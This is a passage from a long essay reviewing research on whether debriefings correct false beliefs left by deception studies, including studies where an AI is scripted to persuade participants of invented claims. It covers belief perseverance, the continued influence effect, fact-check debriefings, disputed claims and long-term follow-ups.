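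If Davies is right, the arguments an AI writes may be easier to retract than the ones it prompts people to think of, much as Barnfield feared with invented polls. If the AI had asked Dana why a microwave oven has a metal screen in its door, she might have come up with a theory about radiation that isn't in the transcript.

### Did the retraction go far enough?

McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) had a less psychological explanation for the 1975 results. In the outcome debriefing, participants learned that their score was false, but they were left thinking that the test was a valid measure of social sensitivity. They could reasonably conclude that they had a true score that nobody had told them. Miketta writes that McFarland and colleagues suggest that participants keep wondering about this true score and use the false one as a starting point for guessing it.

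A revised outcome debriefing explained that both the test and the feedback were fake. Miketta and Friese (2024), in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, report that it eliminated the effects of the false feedback more effectively than the standard version. Some of what looked like stubbornness in 1975 may therefore have been a reasonable response to incomplete disclosure.

Participants' belief that the test was valid cannot excuse all of this perseverance, however. It gave them a reason to keep wondering how well they had done, but those with a false score of 24 still had no reason to guess higher than those with a false score of 10, because the scores were assigned at random. A participant who used her false score as a starting point was making a mistake, even if her question was sensible.

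The rival reading also fits the firefighter experiments less well, because the second debriefing withdrew everything that students had read about the two trainees. But the researchers didn't tell these students that their theory was wrong. They said that they didn't know the true relationship and asked for personal opinions, so students could rely on whatever else they knew about fighting fires. In a study of deceptive AI text, researchers usually know that the claim is false and can say so.

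They can still make the mistake that McFarland and colleagues identified. Dana's closing screen did not mention the Swiss laboratory, so she may have continued to believe the false evidence as well as the false claim it supported.

### Feelings that outlast the deception

Miketta and Friese doubted that the revised debriefing would be enough after a more upsetting deception, since few people's self-respect depends on how well they spot fake suicide notes. In five studies, published in 2019 and included in Miketta's thesis, they used ego threats such as false feedback about participants' intelligence or likeability. Participants who received negative feedback reported lower well-being and interpreted other people's behaviour as more hostile than those who received positive feedback or none. The revised debriefing did not undo this harm, and unwanted after-effects lasted for a day or longer.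 They also tried a self-affirmation exercise, which is meant to restore a positive self-image. Miketta concludes that neither debriefings nor interventions of this sort are as effective as psychologists assume.

Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, describe the 2019 research more favourably than Miketta's own summary does. They list its extensive, personalised debriefing among the revised forms that tend to work better than standard debriefing. Both descriptions can be true if a longer debriefing helps without fully undoing the effects of the deception.

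The 2024 article tested the revised debriefing after ostracism. In two studies, with 85 and 92 university students, participants spent about four minutes playing Cyberball, an online game in which they tossed a virtual ball with two other players controlled by a computer program. In one condition, the program threw each participant the ball twice at the start and then never again. In the other, it gave them a third of the throws.

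Participants read in the debriefing that the other players and their universities did not exist, that the computer had followed a script, and that chance had decided how often each participant got the ball. They had to confirm that they fully understood this and that nobody had actually excluded them. Some rated their mood before reading the debriefing and others afterwards.

In the two studies combined, ostracism lowered positive mood by 0.65 standard deviations, both among participants who had read the debriefing and among those who had not yet read it. It raised negative mood by 0.77 standard deviations before the debriefing and 0.67 after it. Miketta and Friese conclude that the debriefing did not restore participants' mood.

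That conclusion is sound, but the studies were too small to show that the debriefing did nothing. Among ostracised participants, those who were debriefed did better on both measures than those who were not, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The confidence intervals ran from a slight worsening to an improvement of more than 0.6 standard deviations.

In the second study, 52 of the 92 participants answered a follow-up survey. Those the game had excluded were more preoccupied with the experience and felt worse about it, averaging 2.03 on a five-point scale compared with 1.61 for the others. According to the article's abstract, these effects lasted more than a day. The average delay before the survey was 42 hours, but half of the respondents answered within about 11 hours, so the article's other description, "several hours", is safer.

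A bad mood that persists after debriefing is different from belief perseverance. The participants had confirmed that no real person had excluded them, and the studies do not report that they went on believing otherwise. They felt bad because they had just spent four minutes watching other players ignore them, and correcting their beliefs about the game cannot make that experience pleasant. An earlier study suggested that Cyberball can hurt people who know from the start that they are playing against a computer.

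Some psychologists think that feelings also help false beliefs survive. In research by Sherman and Kim that Miketta describes, participants learned invented meanings for Chinese characters, some pleasant and some unpleasant. The researchers then retracted the invented meanings and taught the true, neutral ones. Participants remembered the true meanings but still preferred the characters whose invented meanings had been pleasant. Similarly, patients with severe amnesia from Korsakoff's syndrome preferred a face that researchers had paired with a flattering biography 20 days earlier, although they could recall nothing of the biography. These experiments show that a preference can outlast the information that produced it, but not that the preference makes people believe a retracted claim.

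### The gap that a retraction leaves

In the experiments so far, researchers withdrew all or most of the evidence they had supplied. But often a correction concerns only one detail of a longer story. When people have been told that a detail is wrong and it still affects their later reasoning, psychologists call this the continued influence effect. It occurs even in people who remember the correction, and Swire-Thompson, Ecker and Lewandowsky describe it as frequent even when the retraction is credible.

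Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published the standard demonstration in 1994. Their participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message reported that cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been in the closet where the fire began. Some participants later read a correction that the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions about the fire, some of which required inference, such as why there was so much smoke. Johnson and Seifert counted how often the answers relied on the paint and gas, and compared participants who had read the correction with others who had never read about the paint and gas.

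Many participants still blamed the paint or the gas even though they had read the correction and could repeat it when asked. The timing of the correction, whether immediate or after about five minutes, made little difference. This counts against the idea that people need time to dwell on a false claim for it to survive correction, though they may need only a few seconds to work out that paint and gas would burn fiercely.

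Johnson and Seifert then changed the false detail's role in the story. When the messages mentioned the materials without giving them a causal role, the retracted information did not persist in the same way. They also tested a correction that included an alternative explanation, with evidence that someone had set the fire deliberately. Participants who read about possible arson relied less on the paint and gas than those who only learned that the closet was empty.

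One interpretation is that people build a mental model of an event, linking causes to effects. In this case, paint and gas started a fierce fire, which produced thick smoke. Retracting the claim about paint and gas leaves the fire and smoke without a cause. When asked for a cause, people give the only one they have, because a complete but wrong account is more useful for answering than an incomplete one. An alternative such as arson gives them another cause to use.

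The other main interpretation is that a correction does not erase the original claim from memory, so people remember both. The claim may come to mind quickly because it feels familiar, whereas remembering that it was false, or who said so, takes more effort. Someone who fails to recall the correction in time will rely on the claim, even if their understanding of the event has no gaps.

On the mental-model account, people lack an explanation, so researchers should provide one. On the retrieval account, people fail to recall the correction, so researchers should make it more memorable or give people a reason to search for it. Greenspan and Loftus cite a review which concluded that retractions work better when they come with an alternative explanation, when they are repeated, and when people are warned that misinformation is present. The first fits the mental-model account best, and the other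 two fit the retrieval account.

Johnson and Seifert's results seem to favour mental models, since the paint and gas should have felt familiar whether or not they explained anything. But a detail that explains the fire also has more connections to the rest of the story, so a question about smoke is more likely to bring it to mind. The arson explanation could also work by giving people another answer to retrieve. Participants could repeat the correction, but this doesn't settle the matter, because they were asked about it directly and may not have thought of it a few minutes earlier, while explaining the smoke.

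Both processes probably contribute, and a debriefing can address both with little effort. Dana's researchers could tell her that the laboratory was invented and that microwaves do not make food radioactive. They could add that the waves heat food by agitating its water molecules and stop when the oven switches off, and that the screen in the door keeps them inside while it runs. This would give her an explanation of ovens to replace what the AI told her. Researchers once worried that repeating a false claim in order to correct it would strengthen belief in it, and Miketta's thesis treats this "backfire effect" as a real danger. Later studies have mostly failed to reproduce it.

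### The dispute over the average correction

In *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2023) combined 205 results from 74 reports and found that attempts to correct false scientific claims were on average unsuccessful. The combined effect was d = 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.43. The statistic d expresses a difference in standard deviations, which lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, and a positive value means that the correction helped.

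Data Colada, a research methods blog run by three behavioural scientists, criticised the meta-analysis. Chan and Albarracín replied with a corrected combined effect of d = 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.26). This estimate is smaller and more precise than the original, but its confidence interval still includes zero.

Whether or not the new figure is right, combining such studies is open to objection, because a meta-analysis can put results on a common scale even when they answer different questions. In an invented example, a detailed rebuttal of the claim that vaccines contain microchips reduces belief in the claim by 0.9 standard deviations. In a second study, a one-line warning label on an article about diet moves readers' attitudes to the diet by 0.1 in the wrong direction. In a third, a correction about vaccines does not change people's willingness to be vaccinated. The average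 effect is about 0.27, but none of the three corrections had an effect of that size, and someone planning a fourth would learn little from it. Including a study that was not a fair test of a correction would make the average even less informative.

Critics of this kind of average would therefore rather know which corrections worked, on which claims and by which measure. Chan and Albarracín partly addressed this, finding that corrections worked better when they were detailed, when the topic was not health, and when the issue was not politically polarised. These comparisons are more useful than the overall mean to someone writing a debriefing, though they also depend on the studies being comparable.

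The confidence interval, from −0.04 to 0.26, describes uncertainty about the average effect. The effects of individual corrections can fall outside that range, and the interval does not show that corrections fail. In the first conspiracy-chatbot experiment by Costello and colleagues, a conversation that rebutted each false claim reduced belief to below its starting level. That result is consistent with the meta-analysis, but it does not show that a paragraph at the end of a survey would work as well.

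### When it is reasonable to keep the belief

Keeping a belief after a retraction can be reasonable, though researchers often treat it as a failure of reasoning. Greenspan and Loftus mention research in which jurors were influenced by evidence that a judge had told them to disregard. A judge may exclude a confession because the police obtained it improperly, which makes it unfair to use but not necessarily false. A juror who privately still thinks the defendant did it may be reasoning well.

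People may also have reason to distrust a retraction when it comes from the person who made the false statement. In a debriefing, the researcher admits to having deceived the participant, who then has to decide which of the two statements to believe. Greenspan and Loftus note an old concern that participants may think the debriefing is the start of another deception. Such distrust can't explain the firefighter results, because those students reported no suspicion, but it could matter in a study where an AI has spent several minutes telling someone not to trust the experts.

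A belief may reasonably survive a retraction when people have other evidence for it. Anderson and colleagues accept that invented data can lead someone to notice a real causal mechanism or remember real evidence they had given too little weight. A student who read about the cautious firefighter might have recalled a news story about a crew that died after rushing into a building. That story is still evidence after the researchers reveal that the firefighter was fictional, so the student may be right to think better of caution than they did before the experiment.

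The researchers could lead students to believe that risk-taking makes firefighters better or worse about equally easily. Because the two groups' beliefs moved in opposite directions, at least one group ended up further from the truth. Each student may have drawn a fair conclusion from the reasons they thought of, but the false data had determined which reasons came to mind. Students who read about a successful risk-taker had no reason to look for stories about recklessness, and the debriefing did not prompt them to.

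Anderson and colleagues suggested asking people, after the debriefing, to explain how the opposite might be true. Miketta describes later evidence from Nestler that this can help if people need to think of only a few reasons. When they had to produce many, the original belief persisted, perhaps because the difficulty of finding reasons made the opposite seem less plausible. Nestler also found that asking people for many reasons in favour of the original outcome could prevent perseverance.

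Dana's rating of 40 could be either reasonable or mistaken. If she still thinks the Swiss laboratory is real because the closing screen never mentioned it, she is relying on evidence that nobody has withdrawn. If she knows the researchers invented it, has no other reason to worry about microwaves, and still rates the claim higher than she otherwise would have, she is making the error that Ross and colleagues identified. Asking her why she chose 40 might help tell these cases apart, although people don't always know where their beliefs came from. In both cases, the study has left her with a false belief that the researchers still need to correct.

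## Which debriefings correct false beliefs?

Specific debriefings have corrected false beliefs better than standard ones in comparisons by three research teams, which used political misinformation, a filmed theft and false news stories. But the longer, specific debriefings differed from the shorter, standard ones in several respects at once. In the experiments with the most striking improvement, participants also had to affirm, before giving their final ratings, that they had seen false information.

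### Vaccines, elections and toilets

Clayton and colleagues ran their vaccine and election experiments together in spring 2022, with 1,827 Americans. Some participants saw misinformation, answered questions about it and then read a standard debriefing, as they would in most studies. Others read the debriefing before they answered. The rest saw only placebo content.

In the vaccine experiment, hesitancy exceeded the placebo group's by 14.3 percentage points before the debriefing and by 8.4 points after it. These figures don't establish Clayton and colleagues' conclusion that debriefings do not effectively reduce belief in politically charged misinformation. The 5.9-point drop has a standard error of 3.6 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 13, and the debriefing may have done nothing or removed most of the harm. The experiment does show that some harm remained, since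 the interval around the 8.4 points, roughly 3 to 14, excludes zero.

The election experiment is harder to interpret. It repeated a study by Berlinski and colleagues on unsupported claims of voter fraud, but the claims had no detectable effect on the sample as a whole, so the debriefing had no overall effect to undo. Among Republicans, who trusted elections less to begin with, the debriefing failed on several measures. A subgroup result from a failed replication is weak evidence, but it fits the original study, in which fact-checks shown after the fraud claims did not measurably change people's confidence in elections. So even a correction that names and rebuts a specific claim does not always restore the confidence that the claim reduced.

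Standard debriefings worked much better for non-political myths, such as the claim that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. In a separate experiment with 1,739 people, every estimate was in the direction of more accurate beliefs among those who had seen a myth and then a debriefing than among those who had seen neither. Clayton and colleagues think this is because few people have strong prior beliefs about how toilets flush.

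That may be right, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to political or non-political topics. The toilet experiment used a different pool of participants, and its myths were simple. Someone who has read one surprising claim about plumbing can easily tell which claim "some of this was false" refers to. Judging by topic alone, Dana's belief about microwave ovens should be among the easier ones to correct, but the closing screen did not tell her which of the AI's claims were false.

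What researchers deceive people about also matters in marketing. Kimmel and Smith (2000), in *Deception in Marketing Research*, warn against assuming that effects found in psychology carry over to marketing, where researchers more often mislead people about peripheral matters such as a study's sponsor or purpose than about their fundamental beliefs. Conversely, if a debriefing successfully reveals who paid for a survey, that is little evidence that a similar one could correct a belief about vaccines. Kimmel and Smith also report that the share of studies using deception in two leading marketing journals rose from 43% in 1975–76 to 56% in 1996–97, and they list Misra's 1992 article, *Is Conventional Debriefing Adequate?*, among the field's few investigations of how debriefing affects deceived participants.

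### A fact-check and a button

Clayton and colleagues next tried to improve the debriefing, starting with its timing. In autumn 2022 they moved it to immediately after the main questions. This helped Democrats but not the sample as a whole.

In two experiments in 2023, with 2,789 and 1,983 participants, the researchers kept the early timing and added two elements. Some participants read an extensive fact-check of the misinformation they had seen. They then had to click "I affirm" beside a statement that they knew they had seen false information for the purposes of the research, followed by a sentence rejecting the particular claim. Other participants received a standard debriefing or no information.

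In both experiments, the new debriefing improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 1.25. The standard debriefing had no discernible effect. Two points is a third of the scale's range. An equivalent change on Dana's scale would lower her post-chat rating from 65 to about 32.

It is not clear how much of this was a change of mind. Participants had just affirmed that they had seen false information, so anyone who still believed the claim knew which answer the researchers considered correct. Giving a different answer would also have seemed to contradict that affirmation. Clayton and colleagues say future research should examine whether people's beliefs change sincerely and durably.

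A model by Scoboria and Henkel, which Greenspan and Loftus use to interpret their own results, describes four ways people respond when they learn that something they remember may not have happened: they can defend the memory, reject the feedback, comply with it or give the memory up. Their choice depends partly on how good the feedback is compared with the memory, and partly on how agreeing or refusing would affect their relationship with the person giving it. The model concerns memories, but the distinction between complying and giving something up applies equally well to beliefs. In an online survey, participants have almost nothing to lose by agreeing with the researcher, while refusing might seem to put their payment at risk.

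People can also accept a correction without giving up much of the original belief. Johar and Roggeveen, in *Changing False Beliefs from Repeated Advertising* (2007), found that people were more willing to believe a direct refutation when the advertisement had only implied the false claim, but that direct refutations were more effective when the advertisement had stated the claim outright. This suggests that asking participants whether they agree with a correction is a poor substitute for measuring what they believe.

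People can similarly judge a claim false but keep the attitudes that came with it. Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, argue that researchers focus too much on whether people rate misinformation as accurate and too little on the beliefs, attitudes and intentions that people draw from it. An affirmation is probably best at changing the accuracy rating, since the two involve almost the same question.

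Compliance may not account for most of the gain, however. *Debunking*, an earlier meta-analysis led by Man-pui Sally Chan, combined 52 results from 6,878 people. The average effect of debunking was 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, depending on the analysis. Clayton and colleagues' effect of 1.25 falls in that range, so their fact-check might have achieved much the same without the button. The comparison is loose, because the misinformation in the meta-analysis had unusually large initial effects, of 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, which left more to correct. Chan and Albarracín's later average for corrections of scientific misinformation is far lower, at 0.11.

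Researchers could easily test whether requiring people to affirm a fact-check helps correct false beliefs. They could give everyone the same fact-check, require a random half to affirm it, and compare the two groups' beliefs in a later survey.

Until someone does this, researchers have a reason to be wary of requiring affirmations, apart from their effect on measurement. A participant who reads the fact-check carefully and finds it unconvincing must either affirm a statement they think is untrue or leave the survey. Forcing that choice seems at odds with making amends for deceiving them. Adding an option such as "I have read this but I'm not convinced" would let people answer honestly and show researchers who still needed help.

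### Naming one false detail out of two

Greenspan and Loftus asked their participants about the false information again several days after the debriefing, when they had no recent affirmation to stay consistent with. They also named one false detail but not another, which comes closer than any of the other debriefing experiments to isolating the effect of a single component.

The participants were students who watched a short film of a theft. In the first study's film, a thief takes a wallet from a man's bag while a woman in a grey jacket shouts at him. Some students then answered leading questions that called the stolen item a camera and the jacket red. Others formed a control group and answered neutral versions without these false details. Everyone then took a multiple-choice test on what the thief had stolen and what colour the jacket was.

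In the first study, with 373 students, a research assistant read a typical debriefing aloud to those who had answered the leading questions, so they should have heard it. It explained that the study had included misinformation and why the deception was necessary. About five days later, 75% of those who had first said the jacket was red still said so, and 63% of those who had chosen the camera chose it again.

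The second study, with 439 students, took place entirely online and compared no debriefing, a typical debriefing and an "enhanced" one. In the enhanced version, students also read that such memory errors are normal, how they occur, and how they can lead eyewitnesses to identify the wrong person. They read that the stolen camera was misinformation but read nothing about the jacket. About eight days later, the students took the memory test again. The table shows how many of the students who gave each false answer the first time repeated it.

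| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen item, named in the enhanced debriefing | 76% | 65% | 18% |
| Jacket colour, never named | 77% | 78% | 74% |

The comparison with the jacket makes this result persuasive. The same students read the same explanation of memory errors on the same day, yet nearly three quarters of those who had picked the red jacket picked it again afterwards. Students who received the enhanced debriefing were no longer detectably more likely than the never-exposed control group to choose the camera as the stolen item, but the effect of the leading questions on the jacket answers remained significant after all three debriefings.

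There was no sign that naming one false detail led students to assume everything else was accurate. The jacket error was, if anything, slightly less common after the enhanced debriefing. But students also showed no sign of generalising from the camera and doubting their other answers. A debriefing that lists three of an AI's four false claims will therefore probably correct only those three.

The percentages come from small groups, because only 211 students answered the leading questions, about 70 for each debriefing, and each figure covers only those who first gave the false answer. Greenspan and Loftus did not preregister the study. They also named the stolen item for everyone instead of naming the jacket for half, and a theft may simply be easier to correct than a colour. They counted any answer other than the camera as a success, including a third option that was equally wrong. This is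 reasonable for measuring whether misinformation survives, but 18% is therefore not the proportion of students who were mistaken.

Despite this difference, students gave the typical and enhanced debriefings the same average rating, 4.4 out of 5, for explaining what had happened in the experiment. They reported learning more from the study after the enhanced version (4.0, compared with 3.5). They also reported paying no less attention to the longer text, although each page stayed on the screen for at least several seconds.

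Naming the false answer, a camera, also seems to have helped students who didn't give it either time they were asked what was stolen. Among those who received the enhanced debriefing, average confidence in their answer rose from 3.37 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

Students in the enhanced group also read about how errors arise, but this did not help them with the jacket. In the 1975 experiments by Ross and colleagues, a process debriefing did remove false impressions that an outcome debriefing had left behind. However, all of the debriefed participants in 1975 knew exactly which information was false, because even the outcome debriefing told them that their score was false. Learning how beliefs outlast their evidence may help people only once they know which belief to examine.

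### The cost to true beliefs

In the 896-person experiment in *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs*, the specific debriefing consisted of fact-checks with links to their sources. Only this version significantly reduced belief in false news. That does not quite show that it worked significantly better than the standard debriefing, since two effects can be similar in size even if one just reaches significance and the other just misses it. But together with the results from Clayton and colleagues and from Greenspan and Loftus, this finding makes the standard debriefing hard to defend as a way of correcting beliefs.

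Belief in true news fell slightly after the standard debriefing, as one would expect if readers responded sensibly to a vague warning by trusting every story a little less.

Specific corrections may have a milder version of the same problem. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The experiments examined fact-checking, media literacy tips and media coverage of misinformation, and found that such interventions can make people more sceptical of accurate information too. Fact-checks tell readers which claims are false, so the scepticism presumably comes from the reminder that falsehoods are common.

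Researchers writing a debriefing have the advantage of knowing everything the participant saw, so they can confirm what was true as well as correct what was false. Dana's researchers could have added one line saying that the AI was right about metal in the oven. Researchers could check the effect of such a line by including a few true statements among those that participants rate at the end.

### Which part does the work?

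Researchers who want to write a short debriefing need to know which elements they can leave out. Existing experiments answer this only in part.

| Ingredient | Has anyone tested it separately? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the false claim | Partly. Greenspan and Loftus named one of two details within the same debriefing | Large benefit for the named detail |
| Explaining how people come to make such errors | Partly. The same students read this explanation but saw no mention of the jacket | No clear benefit for the jacket |
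| Explaining why the claim is false | Not in these debriefing experiments, which combined it with naming | Unknown on its own |
| Giving an alternative account | Yes, but in Johnson and Seifert's story about a warehouse fire | Less reliance on the false detail |
| Requiring an affirmation | No | Unknown |
| Debriefing earlier in the survey | Yes. Clayton and colleagues changed only the timing | No benefit overall |

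The evidence that naming the false detail helps correct beliefs is good but incomplete. Greenspan and Loftus did not test a typical debriefing that also named the false detail, so naming may work only alongside the rest of the enhanced version. They point out that in earlier research, naming a false item did not always make people rely on it less. Leaving a false claim unnamed therefore seems to be a serious omission, but naming it may not be enough.

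The best evidence on whether it helps to explain why a claim is false comes from outside debriefing research. *Debunking* found that more detailed corrections were associated with larger debunking effects. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who co-wrote it, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* that merely calling something false, or explaining it briefly, is largely ineffective. However, the experiments compared in *Debunking* differed in many other ways, and surprisingly, detailed corrections were also associated with more persistence of the misinformation. Researchers may have written their most detailed corrections for the claims that were hardest to correct.

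The same meta-analysis found that debunking was less effective, and more of the misinformation persisted, when people had thought up their own reasons to believe it. Researchers could ask participants for these reasons before the debriefing and address them during it.

Advice on how to structure a correction goes beyond the evidence. *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide for people who respond to misinformation, recommends giving a factual alternative, pointing out the faulty reasoning behind the false claim, and restating the fact at the end so that people process it last. In *How to debunk misinformation*, 4,906 Germans each read one of eight corrections about COVID-19 vaccines or genetically modified food. Some corrections were "truth sandwiches", with the myth placed between two statements of the fact, while others put most of the correction at the end. Headlines were either statements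 or questions.

The corrections reduced belief in the myth they addressed, but neither their structure nor their headline made any difference. They did not reduce belief in another myth that none of them mentioned. This resembles the result for the unnamed jacket, but in a much larger and more representative sample. Researchers can therefore spend less time ordering their sentences and more time making the list of false claims complete.

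A debriefing has to come after the false content, which seems to be a good time for a correction. *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation* reports that correcting misinformation afterwards was generally more effective than warning people beforehand, though both reduced reliance on it. ScienceUpFirst's *Yes debunking works* quotes another study in which corrections given after exposure improved people's later judgements of truth more than the same information given before or during it. Neither comparison covers longer delays. The APA's code allows researchers to put off debriefing until the end of data collection, and in that time someone could act on the false belief or pass it on.

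Psychologists once expected debriefing to take much more effort. Miketta recounts that Aronson and Carlsmith proposed in 1968 that a debriefing should ideally last longer than the experiment itself, and that another psychologist, Mills, spent 20 years refining a script of more than three pages. By contrast, half of the participants in Clayton and colleagues' toilet experiment finished the whole survey in under three minutes. Clayton and colleagues hope that one or two parts of their debriefing might be enough, which would suit researchers who pay participants by the minute, but no experimental evidence yet supports dropping any particular part. If one must be dropped, the affirmation is the natural candidate, because no experiment has shown that it adds anything and it makes the final ratings harder to trust.

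### When the truth is disputed

To score how accurate people's beliefs are, researchers need a correct answer, but experts disagree about the answer for some of the claims that researchers most want to study. For example, in Clayton and colleagues' study, participants who had read misinformation about the origin of the pandemic had to affirm the sentence "There is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab."

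That sentence is compatible with a laboratory accident, because scientists can collect a natural virus and accidentally let it escape without having created anything. Many readers would probably not notice this, and would leave thinking that the researchers had ruled out any connection with a laboratory. "No evidence" is also stronger than "no proof". By mid-2023, when these experiments took place, US intelligence agencies had publicly disagreed about whether the pandemic began with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. Someone who had followed that disagreement could reasonably have thought the sentence too strong, but still had to click the button.

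If a debriefing overstates the case, the large improvement in measured accuracy is hard to interpret. A participant whose belief in a claim falls from 5 to 1 on a seven-point scale has become more accurate if the claim is certainly false. If the evidence only makes the claim unlikely, the participant may now dismiss it too firmly, and the researchers would have used a university's authority to replace one unjustified belief with another.

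For a disputed claim, the better target is what participants would have believed without the study, which a never-exposed control can estimate. The debriefing then doesn't have to settle the dispute. It has to withdraw the false evidence and describe the real evidence fairly. Suppose researchers had an AI support the laboratory theory with a leaked memo that it made up. They could write:

> The AI invented the memo it showed you. No such document exists, so it should not affect your view. Experts still disagree about how the pandemic began. Here is a short summary of the main evidence on each side, with links.

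A debriefing that says the evidence was false but leaves the real answer open is honest, but it may correct less. Anderson and colleagues' first firefighter debriefing was similar, and most of the difference between the two groups' beliefs remained afterward. When the real answer is open, people can still support their belief with the reasons they thought of while they believed the false evidence.

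Overstating certainty is not a dependable way to correct false beliefs. According to the University of Zurich's *Effective Science Communication and Countering Misinformation*, a 2023 review of vaccine messages by Whitehead and colleagues found that communicating with certainty about efficacy or risks could backfire. Describing the weight of the evidence and the scientific consensus looked promising, while acknowledging uncertainty had mixed results. Participants in a deception study have more reason than readers of these public health messages to distrust a confident tone, because they have just learned that the researchers deceived them. A summary of the evidence with sources they can check therefore seems the better choice.

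Researchers can often avoid this difficulty by choosing a different claim. A team that only wants to measure how persuasive an AI is can use a claim about microwave ovens, where the answer is settled and researchers can give it in the debriefing. A team that needs the disputed claim, perhaps because it is studying how people reason about the pandemic, has to accept a weaker correction and measure how much of the AI's effect on beliefs remains. If that team also wants participants to affirm a statement, it can limit the wording to what the researchers did. Every participant can honestly affirm "I understand that the AI invented the memo," whatever they think about the laboratory.

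## Do corrections last?

Most tests of debriefings measure belief within minutes, while the correction is still fresh in participants' minds. Dana gave her final rating of 40 that soon after her debriefing. A month later she may have forgotten the chat, the debriefing or both, and her belief could have moved in either direction.

Much depends on whether Dana forgets the chat or the debriefing faster. The chat raised her rating by 35 points and the debriefing lowered it by 25, leaving a rise of 10. If both effects halve in a month, the rise shrinks to 5 points. But if the chat's effect halves to 17.5 points while the debriefing's falls by four fifths to 5, the rise grows to 12.5 points, even though Dana has heard nothing more about microwave ovens. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect, in which a message gains influence over time as people forget the reason to disbelieve it.

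Three studies have followed people up after detailed debriefings. Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy, psychologists at two Irish universities, worked on all three.

### One week after invented COVID-19 news

In May 2020, Greene and Murphy recruited 4,228 people through an Irish news website. Each participant saw two of four fake stories: that chilli peppers slowed the coronavirus, that coffee protected against severe illness, that a drug company had ignored complications from its vaccine, and that the programmers of a contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a firm known for misusing Facebook data. In the debriefing, participants saw their two stories again, learned that the researchers had made them up, and read true information about each topic. They also read about how easily false memories and beliefs form, so this was a specific debriefing with elements of a process debriefing.

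A week later, 1,547 of the participants rated all four fake stories for truth on a scale from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.6, down from 28.9 just before the debriefing. Stories that participants had seen before averaged 18.9, while those new to them averaged 22.1.

Participants rated the new stories 22.1, about 7 points below the original average, although nobody had corrected those stories yet. General suspicion could therefore explain roughly two thirds of the 10-point fall for the corrected stories, since participants knew that the survey came from the researchers who had fooled them a week earlier. The other 3 points are a better estimate of the effect of correcting a particular story, though perhaps a low one, because repeating a claim usually makes it seem truer.

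Greene and Murphy did not ask for truth ratings immediately after the first debriefing, so belief in the corrected stories might have dropped to, say, 5 and risen to 18.9 within the week, or it might have stayed at 18.9 throughout. The study also had no group that went without debriefing, so it can't show how far belief would have fallen anyway.

The people who returned may have been unusually receptive, too. The researchers asked for email addresses after the debriefing, when anyone who felt cheated or disbelieved the correction had little reason to give one. Only 2,282 of the original participants gave a valid address, and 1,738 completed the second survey. The researchers then excluded 191 for failing attention checks or looking up answers, which left 37% of the original sample.

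The evidence on intentions is cleaner because the second survey asked what people planned to do before showing them any stories, so those who had read a given story could be compared with others who had never seen it. Reading the stories a week earlier had no detectable effect on plans to get vaccinated, download the app or eat spicier food, though people who had read the coffee story were slightly less inclined to drink more coffee. But the original effects on intentions were small, so the debriefing had little to undo.

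The debriefing worked least well for the contact-tracing story. At the end of the second survey, participants read corrections of all four fake stories and then reported what they remembered and believed. For this story, 11.5% still reported both remembering and believing it, and another 10.1% reported believing it without remembering it. More than a fifth of participants thus believed the story just after reading that it was invented, compared with 5% to 7% for each of the other stories. About half of the participants had not seen a correction of the contact-tracing story before.

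The debriefing's wording may partly explain this. It called the story untrue but added that there was "no known association" between the app and Cambridge Analytica, which a suspicious reader could take to mean that nobody had found one yet. The story also described a real app, so some participants who said they believed it may have been thinking of the true part.

### Six months after a referendum

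*Fool Me Twice* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) used a longer delay and a separate comparison group. In the week before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, participants read fake campaign stories, including one about illegal posters funded by foreign lobby groups. The debriefing repeated the stories with the word FALSE in front of them. Six months later, 630 of these participants and 474 new recruits read a version of the poster story and a new fake story in which Facebook apologised because someone had sold Irish voters' profiles to Russian campaigners.

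Among returning participants, the rate of false memories of the poster story had fallen from 24% to 14%, while the rate among new recruits was 21%. Returning participants were also less likely to report a false memory of the Facebook story (9% versus 16%). Both gaps are 7 percentage points, so general wariness could explain the whole advantage over the new recruits. When the researchers warned everyone that some stories might be fake, 66% of returning participants and 62% of new recruits identified the poster story as fake, a difference that could easily be chance.

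Results for the true stories suggest that the debriefing did more than make people wary. Returning participants were more likely to report remembering a true event if they had read about it in the first survey (70%, against 44% for a similar event they hadn't read about), so that survey still affected what felt familiar six months later. Without a correction, one would expect reading the fake poster story to increase false memories of it in the same way. Yet people who saw exactly the same version twice reported false memories no more often than people who saw a version blaming the other campaign (13% and 15%). This comparison is imperfect because the two poster stories were nearly identical, while the true stories described different events.

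Wariness also reduced recall of one true story. Only 15% of returning participants remembered Pope Francis's real comments after the referendum, compared with 25% of new recruits, though the groups did not differ on another true story.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. New recruits resembled returning participants in age and interest in the referendum, but the returning participants had signed up for a year of surveys immediately after learning that the researchers had deceived them in the first one. People who resented the deception or doubted the debriefing probably didn't sign up.

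### When the memory stays but the belief goes

In Greene and Murphy's follow-up, people believed the corrected stories less than the new ones but were more likely to report remembering them. For the vaccine story, 7.1% of those who had seen it before reported a false memory, compared with 2.1% of those who hadn't. The researchers did not count people who said they remembered the story from the first survey, but others could have forgotten where they read about the vaccine and assumed it was in a newspaper.

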